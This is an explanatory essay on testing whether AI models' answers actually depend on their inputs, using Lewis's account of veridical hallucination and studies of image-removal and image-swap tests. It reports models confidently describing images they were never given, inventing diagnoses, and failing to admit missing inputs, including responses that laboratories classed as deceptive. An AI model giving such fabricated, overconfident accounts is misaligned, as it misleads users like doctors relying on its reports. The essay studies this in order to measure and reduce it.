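# Testing whether a model's outputs counterfactually depend on its inputs

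## Lucky matches and counterfactual dependence

Tests of counterfactual dependence check whether an AI model's output would have been suitably different if its input had been different. Researchers apply them to systems that answer questions about images, documents and search results, because these systems can give the right answer without using the evidence. The basic procedure is to remove or replace the evidence, run the model again and compare the answers. Interpreting the result is harder, and the standard for doing so comes from the philosophy of perception.

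Suppose a doctor sends a model a chest X-ray, a note that the patient is 70 and short of breath, and the question "Is there fluid around the left lung?" The model says yes and describes a blurred angle at the base of the lung. The patient does have fluid there. The doctor then sends the same note and question again, but the X-ray fails to upload. The model gives the same answer and description. Both answers are correct, but the second can't depend on the X-ray. The first may not have depended on it either, since the note and question were evidently enough to produce the same answer.

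Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that leading models describe images they haven't been given, and that these descriptions look no different from their descriptions of real images. They also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large collection of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on an X-ray benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model used the X-rays. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone also doesn't show whether a single response relied on the image. It therefore runs the same model M on the same question q with and without the image x, and compares M(x, q) with M(∅, q).

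*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes a language model as taking a fragment of text and predicting what is likely to come next, using statistics learned from its training data. The prompt is the input that a user or program gives the model. The model processes this input in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words for text and typically small patches for images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. An agent is a system built around a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools, such as search engines or databases, and reading what they return, called tool results.

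### Lewis's account of seeing

The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, began with an ordinary description of sight. The scene before someone's eyes causes a visual experience through light, the retina and the optic nerve, and the experience roughly matches the scene. If the scene had been visibly different, the experience would have been different too. Lewis asked how much of this is essential to seeing.

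Lewis's first attempt was that someone sees if and only if the scene before the eyes causes matching visual experience. Nothing in a brain resembles a landscape the way a scale model resembles a ship, so he explained matching in terms of the experience's informational content, which is roughly the content of the beliefs it tends to produce. The experience matches the scene to the extent that this content is correct. People differ in how much they infer from the same view (Sherlock Holmes will conclude more than Watson), so Lewis counted only beliefs that the experience would produce in almost everyone.

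This first attempt handles some strange cases well enough. If visual memory makes a person hallucinate a scene from long ago, the old scene causes an experience that matches it, but it is not before the person's eyes, so the person does not see. The attempt fails in other cases. In the Wizard, the scene before Lewis's eyes consists mostly of a wizard casting a spell. The spell makes him hallucinate at random, and by chance the hallucination matches the scene, including the wizard. In the Light Meter, Lewis is blind but has electrodes in his brain that, when on, give him the experience of a certain sort of landscape. A light meter on his head turns them on if and only if the average illumination of the scene passes a threshold. By chance he is facing such a landscape, and it is bright enough to turn them on.

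In both cases the scene causes a matching experience, yet Lewis does not see it. He called this veridical hallucination, an experience that matches the facts only by luck, because it would not have changed if they had. The term extends easily to a model's answers.

One diagnosis is that the wizard and the light meter involve the wrong sort of causal process. It goes back to H. P. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, who argued that perceiving an object requires the object to play a causal part in how things look. Grice imagined an expert who stimulates a man's cortex so that he seems to see a clock on a shelf. There really is a clock on the shelf, but the man's impression continues unchanged when someone takes it away. Grice thought we would say that the man had not seen the clock, because it played no part in producing his impression. (This is already, in outline, the experiment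 of deleting an image from a prompt.)

Grice also recognized that an object can play some causal role in an experience without being perceived. If several torches light several objects on a dark night, tampering with one torch changes how one object looks, but the observer need not see the torch. He therefore proposed to indicate the right kind of causal connection by examples, such as the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand, and to leave specialists to work out the details.

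Lewis replied that requiring the standard process rules out good cases along with the bad. In his Prosthetic Eye example, a miniature television camera on the head feeds a computer, which sends signals through electrodes in the brain to produce visual experience matching the scene. When engineers perfect such devices, Lewis wrote, the blind will see, though by a process unlike the natural one. He conceded that some designs are more convincing than others (an implanted computer seems better than one linked by radio) but found even the least convincing good enough. This helps anyone applying the account to software, because a neural network does not work like an eye, and a standard that required the usual machinery would exclude it before any test.

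Lewis also rejected the idea that the trouble with veridical hallucination is how seldom it is accurate. A long run of hallucinations that match the scene by luck is improbable but possible, and they would still be hallucinations. Conversely, a process that permits seeing may work only once. In Lewis's Loose Wire case, a prosthetic eye has a wire that mostly flops about, so the wearer experiences splotches unrelated to the scene. When the wire happens to touch its contact, the eye works perfectly and the wearer sees, however rarely this happens.

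Lewis thought the proposal about frequency was nearly right, but that it used a range of actual cases over time when what matters is a range of alternatives to the case at hand. A benchmark score has the same limitation because it counts correct answers to actual questions. A model that gets thousands of questions right is rarely just lucky. More often, its answers depend on something other than the image, such as the wording of the questions. For 46% of the questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

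### The condition itself

Lewis concluded that genuine seeing involves a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence of experience on scene. If the scene causes matching experience as part of such a pattern, the subject sees; if it causes matching experience without one, the subject does not. He specified the pattern exactly. Take a large class of alternative scenes and divide it into many subclasses that do not overlap and together cover the whole class. Write E(s) for the experience that scene s would cause. Then:

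1. for every scene s in the class, E(s) closely matches s;
2. for any scenes s and t in different subclasses, E(s) and E(t) are different.

The second clause is needed because an experience can match different scenes by having very little content. Every pitch-dark scene causes a matching experience of darkness, but that experience does not help anyone tell one dark scene from another. Lewis treats seeing as a capacity to discriminate. A model that responds to every chest X-ray with "this is a medical image of the chest" satisfies the first clause but fails the second. Lewis did not require every difference between scenes to cause a different experience, because some differences are invisible.

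Lewis's condition can be met to different degrees, depending on how large the class of alternative scenes is, how many subclasses it contains, and how closely the experience matches the scene. There is therefore no sharp line between seeing and veridical hallucination, and Lewis expected borderline cases such as partial blindness or a crude prosthesis. A single yes-or-no question can show only a low degree of dependence, because the answers sort images into at most two subclasses, however good the model is. A tester who wants evidence of finer discrimination has to ask more questions, or questions with more possible answers.

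Seeing also does not require that a person's visual experience would match every alternative scene, as long as the actual scene is not one of the exceptions. If the scene before Lewis's eyes had included a powerful laser beam aimed straight into them, he would have gone blind at once, without even a moment of matching experience. He still sees now, because the actual scene contains no laser. In another example, a hypnotist arranges for him to seem to see a nice black cat whenever a Martian is present. He sees perfectly well when there are no Martians around.

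Lewis's example The Screen shows what kind of dependence he had in mind. Lewis imagines that he is hallucinating at random, and that each hallucination is determined by the state of his brain a few seconds earlier. A fast computer monitors his brain, predicts the next hallucination, and controls lights on a screen before his eyes so that the screen matches the prediction. His experience therefore always matches the screen. In one sense, his experience would have been different if the screen had been different, but only because a different screen would have had to come from a different earlier brain state. Lewis called this reasoning from an effect back to its causes "backtracking" and excluded it. The screen and the experience are both effects of the earlier brain state and neither causes the other, so he does not see the screen.

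Some of Lewis's verdicts have been challenged. Le Catt (1982), in *Censored Vision*, objected to Lewis's last example, the Censor, which is discussed in "Answers that would have been the same anyway". According to Trimmer (2004), in *An information theoretic approach to veridical hallucination*, Lewis admitted in a later postscript that he had made mistakes in applying the criteria. Trimmer looked for clearer criteria in information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal carries about its source.

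### Four choices in every test

Lewis's condition becomes a test of a model when the model's input replaces the scene and its output replaces the experience. The tester then has to decide which input to examine, which alternatives to compare it with, what counts as a match, and how to change the input.

Lewis was asking about the scene before the eyes, so he didn't have to specify which input he meant. A prompt may contain an image, a question, instructions and earlier messages, and an answer can depend heavily on the question and not at all on the image. An answer can also come from training, which resembles Lewis's example of the remembered scene. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning the name of a test collection raised models' accuracy significantly. They suspected that the models had learned the collection's patterns, and some leaked questions, from public data. An answer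 produced that way may trace back to a real image other than the one in the prompt.

The choice of alternatives matters because an output depends on an input only over some range of alternatives. A contrast input is an altered input that the tester compares with the original. If a model answers differently when a photograph of a cat replaces the X-ray, this shows that it can tell an X-ray from a cat, but not whether it can tell a lung with fluid from a lung without. A contrast input can also be too extreme. If static replaces the image and the model produces nonsense, the result may show little about how the model handles ordinary X-rays, just as the laser beam shows little about how Lewis's eyes handle ordinary scenes.

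An output is sensitive if it changes when the input changes, whether or not it changes correctly. It is a match if it is correct for the input the model was given. Lewis's condition requires both, over a range of inputs. The tester must also decide which part of the output has to match. Kanade and Ganu (2026) report in *Do You See Me* that multimodal models sometimes reach a correct answer while misinterpreting crucial elements of the picture. These cases count as successes if the tester checks only the final answer and not the model's description of the picture.

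The tester has to set the input, rather than collect cases in which it happened to vary and note that the output varied with it. The usual notation for this distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of each value of Y when someone sets X to x, while the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the probability of each value of Y among cases where X happened to be x.

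The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a small example in which two variables are correlated but neither depends counterfactually on the other. Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency, which makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines. In the example, her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and about 12% on days when she does not. If someone makes her eat a banana or keeps bananas away from her, the chance is 26% either way. The correlation disappears because the deficiency no longer affects whether she eats a banana.

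Hospital records could mislead a tester in the same way. Patients with fluid around a lung are more often short of breath, so doctors mention this symptom more often in the notes that accompany these patients' X-rays. In such records, a model that ignored the images and used only the notes would still output "fluid" more often for X-rays that show fluid. If the tester kept the note fixed and changed only the X-ray, the model's answer would not change.

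Knowing what usually happens under an intervention also does not determine what would have happened in one particular case. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Suppose the rate of lung cancer is 11% among people like him who were exposed and 6% among those who were not. These rates do not determine whether Ted would have escaped cancer without the asbestos. The probability that he would have could be anywhere from 45% to 100%, depending on how many people would have become ill only if they had *not* been exposed. Similarly, a model's accuracy with and without an image does not determine whether any single answer depended on the image.

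A tester can give a model the same question with a different image, whereas an epidemiologist can't rerun Ted's life without the asbestos. If the model has no randomness, this test shows what its output would have been with that image. Most models' outputs are partly random, which makes the result harder to interpret. "Deciding whether the output really changed" covers this problem.

### Four images and three systems

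A toy example shows how the choices interact. The question for each of four X-rays is "Is there fluid around the lung?" A and B are dark images of clear lungs. C also shows clear lungs but is bright because of the exposure settings. D is bright and shows fluid.

Three systems answer the question. The image reader detects fluid reliably. The constant guesser always answers "no" because that is the most common answer. The brightness detector answers "yes" for bright images and "no" for dark ones, so it closely resembles Lewis's light meter.

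| Image | Brightness | Correct answer | Image reader | Constant guesser | Brightness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | no | no | no | no |
| B | dark | no | no | no | no |
| C | bright | no | no | no | yes |
| D | bright | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Number correct | | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The image reader has the highest accuracy, but the constant guesser and the brightness detector are tied, even though only the brightness detector responds to the image. The image reader's lead also depends on which X-rays are in the test. Without C, the image reader and the brightness detector both have perfect scores, and with only A and B, all three do.

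Now compare answers across pairs of images, with everything else in the prompt held fixed.

| Change of image | Correct behaviour | Image reader | Constant guesser | Brightness detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C (brightness changes, lungs stay clear) | stay at "no" | stays at "no" | stays at "no" | changes to "yes" |
| A to D (brightness changes, fluid appears) | change from "no" to "yes" | changes correctly | stays at "no" | changes correctly |
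| C to D (brightness stays the same, fluid appears) | change from "no" to "yes" | changes correctly | stays at "no" | stays at "yes" |

Comparing A with D exposes the constant guesser but not the brightness detector, because fluid and brightness change together. Comparing A with C exposes the brightness detector, which responds to the wrong feature, but the constant guesser passes because the answer should stay the same. Only the comparison of C with D is enough by itself to single out the image reader, since it varies the fluid while holding brightness constant. Real images have many features that could serve as shortcuts, and a tester can hold constant only the ones that someone has thought of.

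The brightness detector's "yes" to D is a veridical hallucination in the extended sense, because it is correct but would have been the same for an equally bright image of clear lungs. The image reader's "yes" to D is a grounded answer, since the evidence produced it and it would have changed if that evidence had differed in relevant ways.

### From seeing to answering

Lewis's condition for seeing requires visual experience to vary appropriately with the scene. A tester can apply the same pattern to a model's outputs, for example by checking whether a sentence varies appropriately with an image, without assuming that the model sees or has experiences.

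The standard has the advantage of not depending on how people ordinarily use the word "see", which varies. In *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke gave a version of Grice's clock case to 68 people, mostly students, none with formal training in philosophy. A scientist stimulates your brain so that you seem to see a clock. There is a matching clock in front of you, but the scientist would have given you the same experience without it. Participants rated how far they agreed that they would see the clock on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.4. The most common response was 1, given by a quarter of them, and the second most common was 10. The sample is small, but it suggests that philosophers have been too confident about what everyone would say. People testing a model don't need to settle that dispute, because they can run the model to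 check whether its answer would have changed with the image.

The comparison with seeing is less neat in other respects. Lewis claimed only that his conditions were sufficient for seeing, because he left open whether someone might see without visual experience, or with experience that is systematically wrong but that the person knows how to interpret. Something similar could be true of a model whose descriptions are consistently wrong but whose conclusions follow the image faithfully. Dependence on the image is also not always desirable. If the doctor's note already says that an earlier scan found fluid, a model can reasonably answer from the note, and its answer may be well supported without being grounded in the X-ray. The test shows what the answer depended on, but the person who set the task has to decide whether it should have depended on the image.

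Finally, in Lewis's account, the scene causes an experience, which in turn influences beliefs. The output test skips the middle step because it examines only the model's written answer, which is closer to a stated belief than to an experience. An image might therefore leave a clear trace inside the model without affecting the answer, much as a person can see something clearly and fail to mention it.

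## Removing the input

The most direct way to test whether an answer depended on an image is to remove the image. In a removal test, the tester gives the model each question with its image, then runs the same prompt with the image missing or blanked out. The tester compares how many answers are correct in each run and how often the model answers at all.

Low accuracy without images doesn't show that the questions need images unless the model attempted to answer them. A model that declines every question without an image scores zero, even if it could have guessed most of the answers from the text. But a model that always answers may score well without detecting that the images are missing.

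The tester also has to decide what "missing" means. Asadi and colleagues left the image out and kept the text as it was. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an all-black picture takes the place of every image. In the first case the model receives no image tokens, and in the second it receives tokens for a picture with nothing in it, so the same model may respond differently. (Blanked images are also unlike most of what a model met in training, a problem for "Finding which part of the input mattered".)

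### Why the ratio needs a chance level

Suppose a model's accuracy is a₁ with images and a₀ without them. The accuracy difference is a₁ − a₀, and Asadi and colleagues call the ratio a₀/a₁ the mirage score. One of their benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 five-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so the difference is 17.7 points and the mirage score is 71%. This score does not establish that 71% of the model's performance came from the text.

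That conclusion is wrong because random guessing also earns points. Imagine a model that gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right by looking at the images and flips a coin when there are none. Its ratio is 62.5%, although the text has told it nothing. The remedy is to subtract the chance level c from both scores before dividing:

(a₀ − c) / (a₁ − c)

This correctly gives zero for the coin flipper. The next table shows the results, with c = 20%, for the three models whose MicroVQA counts Asadi and colleagues published.

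| Model | With images | Without images | Difference | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 points | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 points | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 points | 47% | 25% |

The correction changes Gemini-3-Pro's ratio the most, from almost half to a quarter. Even the corrected ratio may overstate how much of a model's score the text alone explains, because c = 20% assumes that every option is equally likely to be correct. If some answers are more common, a better chance level is the score of a system that always gives the most common one, like the constant guesser in the four-image example.

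A small accuracy difference may reflect the questions more than the model. If the text is enough to answer 90% of the questions, images can't add more than 10 points, however well the model uses them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports accuracy gains from the image of 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains, which included chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The difference also hides changes that cancel out. If images correct fifty answers and spoil fifty others, the difference is zero, even though the images changed a hundred answers.

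### Questions that give away their answers

The problem became widely known in 2017 and 2018. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) examined VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" was correct for 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked whether a photograph contained a clock tower, for example, unless it did. Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second, similar image that called for a different answer. A system that ignores the images gives the same answer for both, so it can't get both right.

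Text-only benchmarks had the same flaw. In natural language inference, a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on one standard collection and 53% on another, compared with about a third for guessing. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as words like "nobody" in contradictions. Leading systems did much worse on a "hard" subset made up of the items this classifier got wrong.

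Later benchmark makers often took this second route and filtered out questions that a model could answer from the text alone. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions across 30 academic subjects. Asadi and colleagues describe it as a refinement of an earlier benchmark, with the questions that text-only models could solve removed. The filter evidently became less effective over time, since GPT-5.1 answered 48% of MMMU-Pro correctly without images, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

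### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

To measure models' willingness to answer, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that don't exist. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question by itself, with no further instructions, and used GPT-5 to judge the responses. A response passed if it mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. Any other response counted as a mirage, a confident description of an image that the model was never given. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

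Many of these responses were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing structures one would expect to see in that tissue. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in prompts stating that one image was attached. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered it overall, and they included heart attacks and melanomas that would call for urgent action.

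The 60% rate is probably too high, though even half of it would matter to the doctor whose X-ray failed to upload. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, human annotators checked a judge that used the same instructions but ran on a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. The judge caught 96% of the responses that the annotators considered mirages, but they agreed with only 48% of its positive verdicts. The sample included unrelated images as well as blank ones, and this judge counts any confident answer about an unrelated image as a mirage, so its error on Phantom-0 may be smaller.

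### Accuracy without images

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top. These ratios are not adjusted for guessing, and one of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, had only yes/no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. The format may therefore be part of the reason medical questions seem easier to answer without images.

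The study also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The counts in the table above don't quite fit this, perhaps because they come from a different run. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points.

Most of the multiple-choice prompts told the model that it must select exactly one answer, and the researchers kept this instruction when they removed the images. This made it hard for the models to decline. The results are therefore a fair measure of how well the models could answer from the text alone, but they provide little evidence of what the models would do without the instruction.

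Asadi and colleagues built the text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA from a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), far fewer than the leading models have. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the questions in its original training. The team then trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions without the X-rays. Neither the radiologists nor, presumably, most of the other models had practised on that scale, so the comparison was uneven. The result still proves that the text of the questions contained enough clues to produce a score above the radiologists', but not that the leading vision models used those clues.

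*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation of why ordinary training doesn't get rid of this behavior. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The best possible model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible model that uses it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image, and I(A; V | Q) is the information that the image adds. In the four-image example, where three of the four answers are "no", the question alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the image removes all of it. If 99% of the answers were "no", the image would add only 0.08 bits per question, so using it would barely reduce the training loss. Ordinary training data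 also contain no questions with missing images, so training never penalizes a model for answering such questions.

### How the question is worded

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways. In mirage mode, they used the ordinary prompt, which gave no sign that an image was missing. In guess mode, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to make its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in mirage mode on 23 of the 30 subjects and better in guess mode on five, with two ties.

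They suggest that GPT-5.1 works in two ways. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons cautiously from the information in the question. When it behaves as if there were an image, it also picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is possible, but the added sentences also told the model to write down a reason for its answer, which may have caused the drop instead, and the comparison covers only one model.

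Whatever its cause, the drop means that benchmark makers who have used guess mode to find questions that don't need an image, including the makers of MicroVQA, will have missed some. To measure how much a model can answer from the text alone, testers should try several wordings and take the highest score, since each score is only a minimum. To learn what happens when an upload fails, they should leave the prompt unchanged, because a doctor who doesn't know that the X-ray is missing won't mention it.

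Wording has an even larger effect on willingness to answer. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates on Phantom-0 rose to 90–100%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction to answer directly raised the rate at which one model treated blank or unrelated images as valid, from 45% to 90%.

### Laboratories' own tests

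OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports removal tests on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. When all the images were missing, OpenAI classified 87% of responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them (see "Using the comparison in training and at run time").

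OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reported worse results. When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 still attempted an answer about 34% of the time, whether or not the prompt set strict rules for the output. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time under strict rules and 54% under lenient ones. OpenAI explained that some prompts demanded, for example, only an integer, and that GPT-5.2 put this instruction ahead of admitting that the image was missing. That accounts for the gap between 88.8% and 54%, but not for the 20-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. The 9% for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the report and possibly of the test, so it's less clear that GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

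The models in the Mirage study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with an unavailable search tool, but none with missing images. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that refer to attachments or other material that isn't there.

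### Filtering a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues turned the removal test into a filter called B-Clean. The tester first runs every model being compared on the whole benchmark without images, discards each question that any model got right, and then tests all the models on the remaining questions with images. The tester can also train a text-only model to find more questions to discard, but the published results don't use this step.

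The filter cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240 when the candidates were GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions, and the other two models' accuracy fell from above 60% to 22 or 23%. The filter also removed about three quarters of the questions in MMMU-Pro, but there GPT-5.1's accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's didn't fall.

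Much of the MicroVQA result comes from the way the filter works. If three systems guessed independently and at random on questions with five options, all three would get a given question wrong with probability (4/5)³ = 0.512, so the filter would discard the other 48.8% of the questions even if the text gave nothing away. With ten random guessers, it would discard 89%. The filter discarded 77% of MicroVQA, so the models did better than chance, but lucky guesses account for an unknown and probably large share of the discarded questions.

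The overlap between the models supports the same conclusion. Given how many questions each model got right without images, about 219 MicroVQA questions would have survived if the models' successes had been unrelated. In fact 240 did, so the three models were only slightly more likely than chance to get the same questions right. They may have used different clues, or they may often have been lucky. On MMMU-Pro, about 251 questions would have survived if the successes had been unrelated, but 428 did, which suggests that many of those questions are easier to answer from the text than others.

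GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% (37 of 240) is also below the 20% expected from random guessing. Guessing would score that low by luck about 4% of the time. A more likely explanation is that the filter kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had already got wrong once. A model that ignored the images and always gave the same answer to the same text would score zero on them, whatever its score on the full benchmark. The remaining questions are therefore not a neutral sample of questions that require vision, because they will include many whose wording suggests a wrong answer, along with some that are very hard or have mistakes in the answer key.

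The filter also discards good questions. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, and the filter kept only 37 of those and discarded the other 604. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered just 456 questions correctly, so at least 148 of the discarded questions were ones it got right with the image and wrong without it, four times the 37 that the filter kept. A test of vision needs questions like these, though some of the answers would have changed on any second run. The filter discarded them only because one of the Gemini models had answered them without the image.

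Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean scores depend on which models take part and are useful only for comparing those models. They also point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but even these comparisons are fragile, because the models that swapped places finished about ten questions apart on one benchmark and five on the other. A better filter would run each question several times without the image, shuffle the options each time, and discard only the questions that a model gets right more often than chance.

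### Comparing the two responses

*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) judges single responses by comparing a model's response with the image to its response without it. It labels the response with the image mirage-like if both responses give the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the response without the image says that the image is missing or that the question can't be answered. It labels the remaining cases ambiguous, because the image may have informed the answer or merely triggered a different guess.

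The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier, to try to predict this label from the numbers inside the model while the image was present. A probe can succeed just by detecting topics or phrases that happen to go with one label. To make this harder, they used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image, nearly the same question and opposite labels.

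The researchers trained the probes on these pairs and tested them on other responses, half with each label, so guessing would be right half the time. Simple probes predicted the label with 65 to 75% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and 57 to 72% for the much larger Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was 58 to 67% accurate for Ovis and 45 to 59% for Qwen. The probes did better on every benchmark, but sometimes only slightly. On MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, the probes scored 68.0% for Ovis and the text classifier scored 66.7%. Another type of probe used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image, and reached 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. This accuracy may be partly circular, because the label depends on whether the model declined when there was no image.

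Both models' results were clearest on VQA-RAD, and the researchers suggest that this is because there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text, and in the other, from something like a false image that it forms internally. To measure the clues in the text, they compared the log probability a model gives the correct answer after reading the question with that after an empty prompt ("What is the answer?"). For Ovis, the question raised this figure by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely if the logarithms are natural. On VQA-RAD, it lowered the figure by 0.41. Yet VQA-RAD produced thousands of mirage-like responses, 98% of them to questions that GPT-5-mini judged a person couldn't answer without the picture.

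So the mirages on VQA-RAD are hard to explain by helpful wording alone. But the researchers didn't intervene on the internal states they found, and they present the idea that there are two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. "Following the input's effect through the model" describes the experiments that could test it.

### When both runs agree, and when the model declines

In its labels, *Mirage Probes* treats agreement between the two responses as a sign that the model didn't use the image. That inference can fail. Suppose the image reader from the four-image example answers "no", the most common answer, whenever it has no image. It scores four out of four with images and three out of four without, a ratio of 75%. Its answers for images A, B and C are the same in both runs, so all three would look like mirages. Yet it reads every X-ray it receives, and would have answered "yes" to any that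 showed fluid. A correct answer without the image shows that the image wasn't necessary for that answer, but the model may still use the image when it has one. "Answers that would have been the same anyway" covers such cases.

A change between the two runs can also mislead. The brightness detector treats an all-black picture as dark and answers "no", so blanking image D changes its answer from "yes" to "no", as it does for the image reader. This shows that the answer depended on the picture, but not that it depended on the fluid. Similarly, a model that declines to answer has detected that the picture is blank, which is much easier than reading an X-ray. Testers who count refusals as changed answers can easily overlook this ("Deciding whether the output really changed").

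A model can learn to decline when its image is removed and still answer from the wrong image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on ordinary questions with their images, mixed with the same questions and a blank image, for which the right response was to decline. On 500 new questions, the model declined every time the image was blank and never when it was correct. It also had the highest accuracy of the eleven versions compared, so it would have looked close to ideal in a removal test. The researchers then gave it real images of the right kind that belonged to different questions, such as another patient's scan. According to their judge, the model answered as if the image were the right one 91.6% of the time, compared with 37.2% before the training.

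## Swapping the input for a different one

A swap test replaces the evidence with different evidence that calls for a different answer. It can catch a model that declines to answer from a blank image but will answer from another patient's scan. The tester chooses a replacement input whose correct answer is known, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, runs the model separately on each version, and checks each output against the correct answer for that version.

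Finding a swap that calls for a different answer takes some care. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) tests how models would operate parts of household objects. Sattigeri generated 247 swaps by naming a different part of the same object, but only 19 called for a different action. One object was a keyboard with dozens of keys, and the right action for every key is to push it.

### Scoring a pair

Each pair yields two answers. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of questions, each with several possible answers, and the results are these:

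| Outcome | Did the answer change? | Correct answers in the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | yes | 2 | 40 |
| Changed, right on one | yes | 1 | 15 |
| Changed, wrong on both | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Unchanged | no | 0 or 1 | 40 |

Suppose also that in the 15 changed pairs with one correct answer, the model was right on the original in 10 and on the contrast in 5. In 38 of the 40 unchanged pairs, it gave the original's correct answer twice, and in the other two it was wrong both times. The model then scores 88% on the originals and 45% on the contrasts. Its answer changes in 60 pairs, but it is right on both inputs in only 40. This paired score comes closest to Lewis's condition, because it requires the correct answer to each input as well as a difference between the two answers.

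The two accuracies don't determine the paired score, which is the fraction of pairs where the model gets both answers right. If a model is right on a fraction p of the originals and r of the contrasts, its paired score can be anything from p + r − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and r. Here the range is 33% to 45%, so a tester needs the paired answers to calculate the actual score.

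When two inputs have opposite correct answers to a yes/no question, a model that changes its answer between them is either right on both or wrong on both. Random guessing gets both right in 25% of pairs. A model that always gives the same answer never gets both right, although it scores 50% on the individual questions.

It is also useful to measure how often a model keeps its old answer among only the pairs where it got the original right. In the example, this is 38 out of 88, or 43%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this rate bypass in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. It leaves out questions the model couldn't answer originally, but as a result, two models' rates come from different sets of questions.

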